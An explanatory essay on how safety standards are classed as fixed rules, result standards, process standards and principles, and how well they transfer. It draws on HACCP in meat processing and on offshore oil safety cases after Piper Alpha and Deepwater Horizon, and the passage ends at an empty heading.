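# Process-based and rule-based safety standards, and whether they transfer across contexts

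## Fixed rules, required results and ongoing assessment

A safety standard is a requirement meant to keep a product, workplace or activity from causing unacceptable harm. Governments write many of these standards into law, and industry bodies and firms write others for themselves. Some standards specify exactly what a firm must do, while others require the firm to keep finding, assessing and controlling its own risks but let it choose the measures. Regulators of food, buildings, aircraft and oil platforms have used both approaches. Legislators and developers now face the same choice for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

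Authorities and firms also reuse standards. A country may copy another country's law, or a factory may rely on a safety test done on a different product. Transfer here means using a standard, or the evidence gathered under it, outside its original setting. Whether a transfer works depends partly on the standard's form, so this section describes the forms first.

### Four ways to regulate the cooking of beef

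Raw beef can carry Salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. Cooking kills it if the meat gets hot enough for long enough. A regulator who wants a roast beef factory to cook its meat properly has four basic options.

The most direct standard is a fixed rule, which names the action or design that the factory must use, such as a temperature and a time for cooking beef. RiverStone Health's *Time and Temperature Table for Cooked Beef or Pork (not Poultry)*, a local health agency's copy of federal guidance, lists permitted combinations such as 130°F (54.4°C) for 112 minutes and 131°F for 89 minutes. Every part of every piece of meat has to reach the temperature and stay there for the full time. An inspector can check this with a thermometer and a clock. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), used to regulate roast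 beef this way. It had step-by-step cooking and cooling rules for products linked to outbreaks, according to its public briefing (FSIS, 2022).

A result standard names a measurable result and leaves the method open. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *Requirements for the production of cooked beef, roast beef* (2021), requires a "6.5-log10 reduction" of Salmonella, or another treatment that gives an equivalent probability that no live Salmonella remain. FSIS (1999) explained when it issued the standard that an x-log10 reduction cuts the expected number of organisms by a factor of 10^x, so any one organism survives with probability 1/10^x. For x = 6.5, that is about 1 in 3.2 million. FSIS had first proposed 7, or 1 in 10 million. At 130°F, the table gives 121 minutes of cooking for the stricter target, nine more than for 6.5. A factory with a better oven or a different recipe does not have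 to use either cooking time if it can demonstrate the reduction.

The third option is a process standard, which requires the factory to identify, assess and control its own risks and to keep doing so. Food regulators call their version Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe the steps in *Management-Based Regulation*. The firm draws a flow chart of production and lists what could go wrong at each stage. It then picks out the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, and sets a limit for each. It decides how to check each limit and how often. If a check fails, the firm must find and remove the cause, keep the affected food off the market and act to prevent a recurrence. It records all this and periodically evaluates whether the plan works. In a roast beef factory, the oven is an obvious control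 point, and the limit might well be 130°F for 112 minutes. But the plan also has to deal with hazards that a cooking rule leaves out, such as slow cooling or raw meat touching cooked meat.

Finally, a regulator could rely on a principle, a broad duty whose meaning courts or officials settle when they apply it. The principle "Sell only safe food" covers every hazard, including ones nobody has thought of, but a factory manager may not learn what it required until after someone falls ill.

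These options overlap in practice. When FSIS moved to HACCP, it withdrew the step-by-step cooking rules but kept the table of times and temperatures as voluntary guidance. If a factory follows the table precisely, FSIS treats its process as validated and requires no further scientific proof that the cooking achieves the required reduction. So an American roast beef plant may have a HACCP plan (process) that uses a cooking limit from the table (formerly a fixed rule) to achieve a 6.5-log10 reduction (result). The plant still breaks the law if it ships contaminated meat.

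### The National Academies' grid

*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in the US National Academies' 2018 report on high-hazard industries, sorts regulations by whether they command a means (do this) or an end (achieve or avoid that), and by whether they target a single contributor to the problem, termed the micro level, or the whole problem, the macro level. These two distinctions give four types, each of which corresponds to one of the forms above.

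| | Commands a means | Commands an end |
|---|---|---|
| Single component of the risk | Fixed rule: install a particular type of valve | Result standard: show that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| Whole risk | Process standard: analyse the risks and run a safety management programme | Principle: keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

The grid is useful mainly because the common terms are confusing. People in the field usually call fixed rules "prescriptive" and result standards "performance-based". But the National Academies warn that some also use "performance-based" for process standards, which do not require any particular level of performance. A process standard is quite prescriptive in the ordinary sense, because it specifies how a firm must manage itself, and the firm cannot replace the required analysis with another activity. "Prescriptive" also tends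 to sound bad and "performance-based" good. When a regulator announces a move from prescriptive to performance-based regulation, that may not mean anyone will measure performance.

Safety cases and requirements for safety management systems are also process standards under this scheme. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety management system consists of a firm's standing arrangements for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, checking controls and learning from incidents.

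Few regulators use only one type of rule. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) gives the example of American pipelines. The regulator requires operators to apply a low-voltage current to steel pipe to prevent external corrosion, because engineers understand this corrosion well and the remedy works under a wide range of conditions. The pressure a pipe can withstand depends on the steel, the wall thickness and the method of manufacture, so the regulator gives a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer adjust the rest. The risk of damage from digging depends on who lives and works near the pipe, so operators must write their own damage prevention programme to fit the local risks, as well as take part in a "call before you dig" scheme.

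### When a process standard makes sense

Coglianese and Lazer give the best-known account of when a regulator should prefer a process standard, which they call management-based regulation. They distinguish the three types of standard by the stage at which the regulator steps in. Process standards apply when the firm plans, fixed rules when it acts, and result standards when its output appears. The choice among them depends on two conditions.

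The choice of standard depends partly on whether the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. If it can, a result standard will usually be best, because each firm can look for its own cheapest way to comply. The choice also depends on whether firms are similar to each other and stable over time. If most of them run similar operations with stable technology, the regulator can work out a good method once and require it everywhere. The case for a process standard is strongest when results are hard to measure and firms are too varied or change too fast for one method to suit them all.

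Meat processing fits this description fairly well. Under the older system, inspectors looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that could not detect microscopic contamination. Laboratory tests can detect it, but they cover only a sample, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the factory before the results arrive. The firms also vary enormously, since USDA regulates products ranging from raw ground beef to meat-topped pizza.

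Coglianese and Lazer take seriously the objection that a firm knows more than its regulator and may not use that knowledge in the public's interest. A manager who discovers a hazard that would be expensive to fix and that no inspector would notice has a reason to leave it out of the plan. The result is paper compliance, where documents satisfy the requirement without changing the risk. The regulator can make the planning requirements more detailed, but then it loses the flexibility that was the reason for choosing a process standard. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals asked firms for little more than a good-faith effort to identify ways of using less, and did not require them to carry out their own plans. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. It is not clear in general what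 level of detail between these two a regulator should choose.

### What happened after HACCP

HACCP is a good test because food poisoning is common enough to measure. The United States phased in HACCP for meat and poultry between 1997 and 2000.

Compliance was poor at first. According to Coglianese and Lazer, USDA reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01 and found significant violations in 44. In 42, the hazard analysis, on which every other step depends, was incomplete. The 47 plants were slightly under 1% of the total, so the national rate could have been different, but chance is unlikely to explain violations in 44 of them.

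Contamination nonetheless fell. USDA's tests found Salmonella in 10% to 60% fewer samples than before HACCP, depending on the product. The improvement in poultry seems to have lasted. FSIS (2024) reports a 50% decrease in prevalence since it set its Salmonella limits, and a federal advisory committee, NACMCF (2023), cites a 75% decrease on chicken parts between 2012 and 2020.

It is much less certain that fewer people became ill. A USDA study estimated that the new safeguards had prevented 190,000 cases of Salmonella poisoning from broiler chickens, according to Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012). The study compared 2000 with 1995, and the share of contaminated carcasses fell by 56% over those years, according to the NCC Washington Report (2012), a chicken industry newsletter. The estimate of 190,000 cases comes from a model that combines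 illness surveillance with surveys of slaughter plants, not from a count of patients, and it was produced by the department that wrote the rule.

In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) did count patients. Among about 200 million hospital records of Americans aged 65 and over from 1991 to 2004, they found 27,790 that involved Salmonella. They fitted one trend line to the years before 1997 and another to the years after, adjusting for the summer peak. If HACCP had worked as hoped, the second line should have fallen faster. Nationally, the hospitalisation rate fell by roughly 4.6% a year in both periods, and a test found no significant change in slope (p = 0.92). On the Pacific coast, the decline became significantly faster after 1997, while in the East South Central states, around Alabama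 and Tennessee, a steady decline stopped. The slope did not change significantly in the other seven regions.

This does not prove that HACCP failed to prevent illness. The study had no comparison group without HACCP, so hospitalisations might have risen had it not been introduced. The study also puts the break at the start of 1997, although many plants came under the rule only later. And it covers Salmonella from every source, not just meat. FSIS made this last point when critics observed that contamination of chickens had fallen by about 60% with no change in human illness. WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness* reports that FSIS said less illness from one food could be hidden by more from others. That is possible, but FSIS could have given the same answer whether or not it was true. Twelve years later, NACMCF still found no fall in overall Salmonella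 illness to match the fall in poultry contamination, and no fall in the share of illness that outbreak data attribute to poultry.

The 1996 rule was also more than a process standard, because FSIS introduced HACCP together with compulsory testing for E. coli and limits on Salmonella. The fall in contamination could therefore be due to the plans, the tests, the limits or some mixture. Economists at the USDA Economic Research Service estimated that process regulation accounted for about a third of the reduction in positive samples and actions that managers chose for themselves for about two-thirds, though regulation accounted for half or more in roughly a quarter of plants. The effect of HACCP is also hard to isolate in Sweden, which brought HACCP-based checks into animal feed production in 1984 and, in the same year, made Salmonella checks on chicken flocks compulsory and stopped compensating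 farmers for infected birds. *The Importance of Hazard Analysis by Critical Control Point*, a study of Swedish feed, reports no particular change in infected flocks for four years and then a considerable decline, which any of these measures might explain.

Ollinger and Mueller (2003) estimate in *Managing for Safer Food* that the American rule raised wholesale meat and poultry prices by only about 1%. The rule made meat cleaner, but the evidence that it also made people healthier is much weaker.

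### The cost of writing and the cost of applying

Coglianese and Lazer's conditions concern what a regulator can know, while Kaplow's (1992) argument in *Rules Versus Standards* concerns how often the regulator will use a given standard. Kaplow compares rules, whose content the authorities settle in advance, with "standards", whose content they settle only after people have acted. Kaplow's "standards" correspond to what this section has called principles. A rule takes more work to write, because someone must do the research and make the decisions beforehand, but a principle takes more work to apply, because each firm has to guess what it requires and each judge or official has to work out the answer afresh.

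Suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour each time somebody applies it, while a principle takes 10 hours to write and 4 to apply. After n uses, the rule has taken 100 + n hours and the principle 10 + 4n, so the totals are equal at 30 uses, when each has taken 130 hours. For 10 uses, the principle takes 50 hours and the rule 110. For 300 uses, the principle takes 1,210 hours and the rule 400. Rules therefore take less work overall when situations are frequent and similar, and principles take less when they are rare or peculiar.

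Now suppose that the 300 uses are spread over k settings, such as different products or countries, and that each setting needs its own rule. The rules then cost 100k + 300, while the principle still costs 1,210 because the same broad wording serves everywhere. Rules are cheaper with up to nine settings (1,200 at nine) and more expensive with ten or more. The comparison therefore depends on use per setting as well as total use. When there are many settings, each one needs about 33 uses to recover the cost of its own rule.

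Much therefore depends on whether each new setting needs a new rule. If the authorities could check and adapt the existing rule for 20 instead of writing another for 100, rules would stay cheaper up to 41 settings. Using the existing rule unchanged would be cheaper still, but the calculation leaves out the harm that follows when a rule does not fit. In cooking, for example, FSIS could not use its beef table for everything, and its 2021 guideline has separate tables for chicken and turkey.

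The same arithmetic helps explain the appeal of a process standard. Under HACCP, each factory in effect writes and pays for a rule for its own production line. But the regulator still has costs, because it needs people who can judge hundreds or thousands of different plans. Officials in USDA's two largest inspection offices thought it would take up to five more years just to review the plans they already had.

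Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is, which critics of fixed rules often fail to do. A rule can be crude, like a single speed limit, or intricate. If one cooking time is wrong for large joints of beef, that is a reason for a more detailed rule, not necessarily for a principle. People are also more likely to follow a requirement if they can find out what it is before they act, an advantage of advance rules that the numbers above don't include.

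### Why accident records rarely settle the matter

Comparing accident counts usually cannot show which kind of standard better prevents the worst accidents, because those accidents are too rare.

Suppose a country's 300 offshore oil platforms operate for ten years without a major accident. At 95% confidence, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 per platform per year, which would mean a major accident somewhere roughly every three years. To derive this limit, let p be the chance of a major accident on any one platform in any one year. If the 3,000 platform-years are independent, the chance of no accident in any of them is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.001.

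Such a record also does little to distinguish a good regime from a mediocre one. If the true rate were ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a decade without a disaster would be about 74%, so even a very safe country has about a one in four chance of at least one disaster in that time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 accident-free installation-years, or a century for 300 platforms. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is unlikely over a century of changing technology.

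Regulators might turn to smaller, more frequent events, such as injuries at work. But the National Academies caution that fewer injuries during drilling or helicopter transport may have little discernible effect on the factors that lead to explosions and capsizings, because a catastrophe tends to come from several things going wrong together. Financial losses are an alternative, but changes in them are hard to attribute to a standard. Coglianese and Lazer note that damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the American process standard for chemical plants dates from 1992, so half of that period came before it.

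The case for using a process standard is strongest where results are hard to measure, but this also makes it hard to find out whether the standard worked. Even with about 1.4 million Salmonella infections a year in the United States, researchers still disagree about how HACCP affected them. Anyone who claims from accident figures alone that one safety regime for oil platforms or aircraft is better than another should explain how they overcame this difficulty.

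### What moves when a standard moves

A country or company that has "adopted" a standard from elsewhere may have taken over the text, the evidence or the institutions, and each of these transfers differently.

The text of a process standard or principle is easy to copy into a new setting because it contains little that is specific to one place. Many governments have copied the steps of HACCP into law, since it is now a globally accepted approach to food safety. A cooking table for beef is wrong for turkey, whereas "identify your hazards" is good advice for either. But somebody in the new setting still has to do the specific work that the general wording leaves out.

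Evidence is harder to transfer, because a test supports a conclusion about the conditions in which it was run. The beef table, for example, comes from Appendix A, guidance that FSIS wrote for a limited range of products and that factories then used to justify how they cooked others. In *Appendix A Guidance on Relative Humidity and Time/Temperature for Cooking/Heating* (2020), FSIS set out how far the guidance could support different ready-to-eat products. Its later guidelines list what FSIS calls "scientific gaps", common cooking and cooling processes for which factories had been relying on the guidance. Factories that had used the older versions had to switch to the 2021 version or find other scientific support, and FSIS planned to start checking in December 2022. The old numbers were good evidence for the products they were based on, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about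 cooked meat in general.

The institutions are the inspectors, laboratories, courts and trained staff that make a standard work. A government cannot copy these from a document, and the history of HACCP suggests that they matter a great deal. Two US agencies and Canada enforced essentially the same HACCP steps in quite different ways, which the steps alone would not reveal. USDA inspectors were in meat plants continuously, but many could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was good. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees fish, visited each processor about once a year and looked at a single product line. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork. After three years, most fish processors still had plans that broke the FDA's rule. Canada, which had more resources, required fish processors to get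 their plans approved in advance.

Some arrangements between countries depend almost entirely on institutions. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's approval instead of doing its own full review, so it needs confidence in how the other authority works as well as in what the other authority's rules require.

HACCP is also used in places where public institutions are still developing. *Evaluation of the Microbiological Status of Cattle Carcasses in Mongolia* compares carcasses from two slaughter plants and reports lower contamination where HACCP was in use. The difference was clear on the rump, smaller on the flank and not statistically significant on the brisket. With only two plants, the difference could easily be due mostly to better equipment or management. The study ends with a call for a nationwide policy from the Mongolian government.

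## Offshore oil: the safety case after Piper Alpha

Offshore oil suits a process standard by Coglianese and Lazer's criteria, because platforms vary, their technology changes quickly and disasters are rare. Britain nonetheless relied mainly on detailed rules until 1988, when a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men. Britain then required a safety case for every installation, and other countries have since copied or considered copying this approach.

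### The British rules before 1988

*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the British government, keen to profit quickly from North Sea gas, created its first offshore safety regime in 1964 by copying, almost word for word, licence terms written for onshore drilling in 1935. The licence required companies to obey the minister's instructions on safety. The minister had no offshore expertise and told them to follow an industry code of practice, which had no legal force. If a company ignored the code, the only apparent sanction was to revoke its licence, which would usually have been far too drastic. The licence also didn't bind the subcontractors who did much of the work. In December 1965, the drilling rig Sea Gem sank and 13 people died.

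The inquiry into the sinking recommended a legal code with credible penalties, citing the United States as an example. It also said that the industry was so large and complex that generalisations could be "inapt and dangerous". Paterson points out that this is an odd reason to write general rules. Parliament passed an act in 1971 and left the details to regulations, so that officials could update them as technology changed. Officials took until 1980 to finish the initial eleven sets of regulations, which covered subjects such as construction, life-saving appliances and fire-fighting equipment. The first rules on safe working came out in 1976, after the large Forties field had started producing oil. The rules on controlling wells, which are meant to prevent blowouts, came last.

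Policy on land was moving in the opposite direction. In 1972, a committee chaired by Lord Robens concluded that Britain had too much safety law, which made safety look like the government's job. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 therefore gave employers broad duties, and a new regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), enforced them. From 1977 the government applied part of the act offshore, but it kept the detailed offshore rules and left enforcement of both to the Department of Energy, which also promoted and licensed production. Another committee reviewed this arrangement in 1980 and recommended keeping it, but two members dissented, warning that the regulator and the industry might have "shared values and membership of closed groups".

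Companies in the 1980s therefore had to follow both fixed rules and a broad duty, under a regulator with a conflict of interest, so what happened next is not a clean test of fixed rules.

### The fire and Lord Cullen's diagnosis

Piper Alpha used a permit-to-work system, in which written permits tell each shift what equipment is out of service. On 6 July 1988, the system failed, and workers started a pump that the previous shift had not finished maintaining. Gas escaped and exploded.

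The explosion disabled emergency systems, including fire control. Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, shared pipelines with Piper Alpha and kept pumping oil and gas, which fed the fire. Piper Alpha's manager made no attempt to save lives, and neither the platform's standby vessel nor a fire-fighting vessel that happened to be nearby made much difference.

Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He criticised the operator, Occidental, for a superficial attitude to the risk of a major emergency. Safety arrangements were often missing, and staff often ignored the ones that existed. He was equally critical of the Department of Energy, whose inspections he called "superficial to the point of being of little use".

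Cullen also argued that the form of the rules had contributed to the problem. Detailed rules encouraged operators to aim for compliance instead of studying the risks on their own platforms, though only they were there every day. The rules also dealt with equipment item by item, while the disaster had come from several parts of the system interacting. Separate rules on fire pumps and pipelines do not cover what happens when an explosion destroys the pumps and the pipelines keep feeding the fire. The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for each installation. He also wanted HSE to take over as regulator and goal-setting rules to replace most of the detailed ones.

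The argument about interactions is persuasive. The rest of the diagnosis is less clearly about the form of the rules, because a company that ignores its own permit system might also ignore its own safety case, and competent inspectors might have caught the problem under the old rules. The government accepted all 106 recommendations, so it changed the type of standard and the regulator together, and, as with HACCP, it is hard to tell which change improved safety.

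### What the operator submits

The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 apply to fixed platforms and mobile rigs. The operator or owner writes a separate safety case for each installation.

The safety case begins by describing the installation, its surroundings and what happens on it. The operator then identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident. The 1992 definition of a major accident covers fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances that involve death or serious injury, as well as major structural damage, helicopter collisions, certain diving failures and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people.

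Next, the operator evaluates each risk. For the more serious and complicated ones, it may use quantified risk assessment, which multiplies together the estimated chances of each step towards an accident. Suppose a compressor has a 1 in 50 chance of a large gas leak in any year, a leak has a 1 in 20 chance of catching fire, and the fire has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the fire wall and killing 20 people. The chance of all three happening is 1 in 10,000 per year, and the expected number of deaths is 20/10,000, or 0.002 per year.

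The operator then describes its controls and argues that they reduce the risk far enough. It also has to plan for the controls failing. Cullen wanted every case to show that people would have a temporary safe refuge in a major emergency and could then escape. Finally, the operator describes its safety management system and how it audits that system. It must consult the workers' safety representatives, though it does not have to accept their proposals.

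Fixed rules remained in use. The National Academies give the example of lifeboats. British regulations require only a means of safe evacuation, but under HSE's code of practice there should usually be enough places in motorised survival craft for 150% of the people on board, unless the operator can justify a different standard. Operators also often support their safety cases by promising to follow detailed industry standards.

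### As low as reasonably practicable

The operator has to show that it has reduced risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The phrase comes from the duties in the 1974 act, but the idea is older. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert. This test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, under which an employer could reject a precaution that costs slightly more than it is worth.

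Suppose that a new shutdown valve would halve the compressor risk above, preventing 0.001 expected deaths per year, or 0.02 over 20 years. If we value preventing a death at £2 million, the valve's benefit is £40,000. If the valve costs £100,000, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under ALARP, an operator that didn't want to install it would have to argue that a cost of 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate, and the law does not give a number for "grossly".

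The answer also depends heavily on the operator's estimates. If a leak has a 1 in 5 chance of catching fire instead of 1 in 20, the valve is worth £160,000 and passes even the ordinary test. The regulator has to be able to challenge the 1 in 20 estimate, because checking only that the operator did a calculation won't reveal this kind of mistake.

### Acceptance, refusal and revision

HSE must accept a safety case before the installation may operate. Its specialists in fields such as well engineering, structures and fire review the parts that concern them and send questions to the operator. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) describes two levels of serious objection. The operator must resolve a Level 1 issue before HSE will accept the case, while a Level 2 issue may prevent acceptance. By the end of March 1995, HSE had raised 13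 Level 1 issues and 575 Level 2 issues, and operators had resolved most of them. In a sample of the issues, almost 45% were about engineering, 40% about hazard analysis and 15% about management. Operators' responses included modifying equipment and improving the fire protection on escape routes.

HSE thus usually negotiates with the operator rather than refusing a safety case outright. The operator pays for this, because HSE recovers the cost of assessing safety cases from the industry, according to its *Offshore oil and gas* web page.

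Acceptance gives the document legal force. An operator that fails to follow the procedures in its own safety case may commit a crime. It must also revise the case as often as necessary, and if a revision makes the case materially different, HSE has to accept it again. The 1992 regulations required operators to resubmit every case every three years. HSE came to think that each round achieved less than the last, and in 2005 new regulations replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years. After acceptance, HSE can comment only on material changes and on failures to comply with the case, according to two safety consultants, Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*

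HSE also inspects installations, and in 2015 it carried out 135 planned inspections on 104 of them. It found more than 750 failures to comply through these inspections and 92 investigations, but issued only 35 enforcement notices and resolved the other cases by different means.

### The regulator's early evidence

HSE published its interim evaluation in 1995, before the new regime was fully in force. The evaluation combined two of HSE's own studies with three that HSE commissioned from Aberdeen University.

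Thirteen safety cases had enough data to compare risk before and after the operators' planned improvements. The operators' calculations, which assumed that they would complete the work, put the expected number of deaths on these installations at 4 per year before the improvements and 1.19 after, a reduction of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE said the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause, since companies were also responding to the disaster, other laws and commercial pressures.

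The surveys have a similar problem. Managers at 21 companies generally liked the regulations, and nine of the companies said they had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve gave more credit to the Cullen report. Of 1,102 offshore workers who returned a questionnaire, 72% said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident that someone was managing the risks. Yet more than one in five thought HSE wrote the safety cases, and almost one in four thought they were HSE's instructions to companies. Because many of the workers misunderstood the system, their confidence may be weak evidence of how well it works.

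The safety case regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, near the bottom of the range that HSE had forecast. HSE expected benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion by 2006, with only £1.1 billion coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and the rest from fewer ordinary accidents.

### Gas and oil leaks from 1995 to 2011

The Piper Alpha disaster began with a hydrocarbon release, the industry's term for a leak of oil or gas. These leaks happen often enough to be counted, and Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp used them to test the safety case regime in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*

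The study combined official records of releases with a list of installations, grouped by type, age, water depth and part of the North Sea. It then modelled the annual number of releases per installation in each group. Its main estimate is that, after adjusting for those four characteristics, the release rate fell by 3.2% per year between 1995 and 2011, or about 41% over the 16 years.

This figure comes from a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. The actual counts varied much more, so the researchers also used a negative binomial model, which allows for the extra variation. Both models show a statistically significant fall, but neither does when it includes the oil price.

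| Adjusted for | Poisson model, change per year | Negative binomial model, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Installation characteristics | −3.2% (significant) | −3.6% (significant) |
| The same and oil price | −0.8% (not significant) | −5.1% (not significant) |
| The same, oil price and production | +2.1% (not significant) | −2.9% (not significant) |

The oil price belongs in the model because it affects how hard companies run their platforms and how much they spend on maintenance. Including it makes the estimates imprecise and moves them in different directions. The data cannot separate the effect of the price from that of the passage of time, so these results do not show that oil prices caused the fall.

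The timing also weakens the claim that the 1992 regulations caused the fall. In a version of the model with a separate estimate for each year, the release rate stays within about 8% of its 1995 level until 2004, then drops to about 42% lower by 2008. HSE's campaign against hydrocarbon releases, which included inspections between 2000 and 2004, fits this pattern at least as well as the 1992 regulations do. The same version puts the 2011 rate at 4.7 times the 1995 rate. That is hard to believe, because the trade news site Energy Voice reports from the same research that releases fell from more than 300 in 1994 to just over 100 in 2011. The data or the model is probably wrong for that final year.

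Even with a perfect estimate of the trend, the study could not establish that the safety case regime caused the 3.2% annual fall, although Energy Voice says it did. The data begin after the regulations came into force, so the study can't compare the new regime with the old one. It also has no comparison group, because every British installation came under the regime. The trend therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed over the period, such as better equipment, different reporting habits and the industry's own campaigns.

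For the same reason, the series can't show that safety cases had no effect. If they produced a single large improvement between 1992 and 1995, when operators were writing them for the first time and fixing what they found, the series would not include it and the rate would look flat afterwards. To find out, we would need comparable records from before 1992, or from a similar country that kept its old rules.

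The figures for the worst leaks are more encouraging. Acheampong and colleagues report that major releases fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12. Of the 4,294 releases recorded between 1992 and 2012, only 192 were major and almost half were minor, so a model that counts all releases equally could miss much of the improvement that matters. However, these averages are not adjusted for the number or age of platforms.

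The absence of another disaster like Piper Alpha is also weak evidence that the safety case works. The fire came 17 years after the 1971 act. If such disasters had kept occurring at random, at an average rate of one every 17 years, the chance of having none in the next 17 years would still have been about 37%.

### Neglected maintenance

HSE's own inspectors produced the most serious evidence against the regime. During the campaign against leaks they had noticed that platforms were deteriorating, so HSE inspected about 100 installations and published the results in 2007. According to Paterson's summary, the main structures were in reasonable condition, but pipes and valves were getting worse, and companies had trouble keeping track of which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. Standards varied even between platforms run by the same company. HSE thought engineers had lost influence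 within oil companies and that senior managers did not properly understand the danger of running with degraded safety equipment.

The safety case regime applied to all of these installations. Operators were supposed to keep the safety case up to date with the real condition of the platform, as a "living document", but the inspections suggest that many did not.

Paterson takes the findings seriously but concludes that the regulator should implement the approach better, not replace it. He argues that the industry is too complex for officials to write detailed rules for all of it, but that they can reasonably look for what operators are failing to see. HSE also found the problem before a disaster exposed it, which counts in the regime's favour. However, the documents had not revealed the problem, and HSE found it by sending people to look at valves.

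### The American response to Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died and about 5 million barrels of oil escaped. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster criticised the American rules in terms much like Cullen's, saying that hundreds of pages of technical requirements could not deal with the risks of new technology and deeper drilling. It recommended an approach based on the risks of each facility, similar to the North Sea safety case.

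The United States adopted part of the safety case approach. Six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, it issued a rule requiring operators to have a safety and environmental management system, or SEMS. Operators must analyse their hazards, write operating procedures, manage changes, train staff and investigate incidents. The disaster made the rule more urgent, but the regulator had first proposed one years earlier, because its inspections and accident investigations suggested that technical rules were not producing good communication with contractors or proper maintenance.

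British operators must persuade the regulator that a particular platform is safe before starting work, whereas American operators must have a safety management system that contains the required elements, which auditors check afterwards. The United States also kept its technical rules, which even specify yellow signs with black lettering to warn of hydrogen sulfide.

Officials at the new regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), told the National Academies that operators seemed more interested in documenting the programmes the new rule required than in applying them. Many adopted standard programmes instead of designing their own. BSEE, which had originally let operators audit themselves, responded by requiring outside audits. Because it could not accredit the auditors itself, it gave that job to the Center for Offshore Safety, part of the American Petroleum Institute,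 the industry's trade association.

In 2013, a European Union directive extended the safety case to offshore operations throughout the Union. Oil companies had already taken the approach to other countries on their own. In HSE's 1995 survey, 15 of 16 operators said the British regulations had benefited their overseas operations, and three large companies said they used safety cases worldwide.

### Why the regimes differ

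Norway moved away from detailed rules before Britain did, after the Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in 1980, killing 123 people. Cullen drew on Norway's approach. A Norwegian operator applies for the regulator's consent before it begins an activity such as exploration drilling. The application covers much the same topics as a British safety case.

In 2018, the National Academies compared the British, Norwegian and American regimes. Their figures, mostly from 2015 and 2016, show how different the supporting institutions were.

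| | United Kingdom | Norway | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central process requirement | Safety case, which HSE must accept | Application for the regulator's consent | SEMS, which outside auditors check |
| Installations | About 300 production facilities and 20 mobile units | About 80 platforms and 60 mobile units | About 2,100 platforms and 60 mobile rigs |
| Regulator's staff | About 125 in the offshore division | About 170 | About 120 inspectors and 130 engineers |
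| Usual oversight | Announced visits of 2–3 days by specialists | Teams working alongside the operator's staff onshore | Visits of a few hours, sometimes unannounced, with a checklist |
| Workers | Operator must consult safety representatives | Elected representatives contribute a statement to the application | No unions offshore |

There are about nine installations for each American inspector or engineer, fewer than three for each member of the British offshore division, and less than one for each member of the Norwegian regulator's staff. The comparison is rough because many American platforms are small and simple, and the staff figures do not cover exactly the same jobs. The staff also need different expertise, since an American inspector with a checklist needs to know the rules, while someone assessing a safety case needs to recognize whether the operator has missed a hazard. When Norway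 changed its approach, its regulator had to retrain staff and hire many technical experts. BSEE has struggled to recruit engineers because the industry pays much more.

Workers provide another check in the North Sea, because they know whether people follow the procedures in a document and their representatives have a legal right to see or discuss it. Union officials said workers were wary at first, because they were used to clear rules and worried that they couldn't evaluate an operator's own plan. Norway set up a permanent forum for government, companies and unions partly to win workers' trust. An American refinery union official had a similar worry about SEMS and doubted that offshore workers were participating enough to make it effective.

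The legal traditions also differ. British law gives the operator a broad duty and lets it argue about what is reasonably practicable. American law requires the "best available and safest technologies" that are economically feasible, and the Secretary of the Interior decides which ones qualify. American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules for comment and expect companies to contest them. British and Norwegian regulators spend more time working out solutions with operators in private. The National Academies concluded that BSEE could not practically copy this degree of collaboration.

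These differences are a good reason not to have applied the British system to all 2,100 American platforms, but a weaker reason not to have tried it on the most dangerous ones. About 50 deepwater installations produced most of the oil and gas, and large companies ran most of them. Regulators would have needed far fewer expert reviewers if they had required safety cases only for those installations and for deepwater drilling.

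### Secrecy, trust and paperwork

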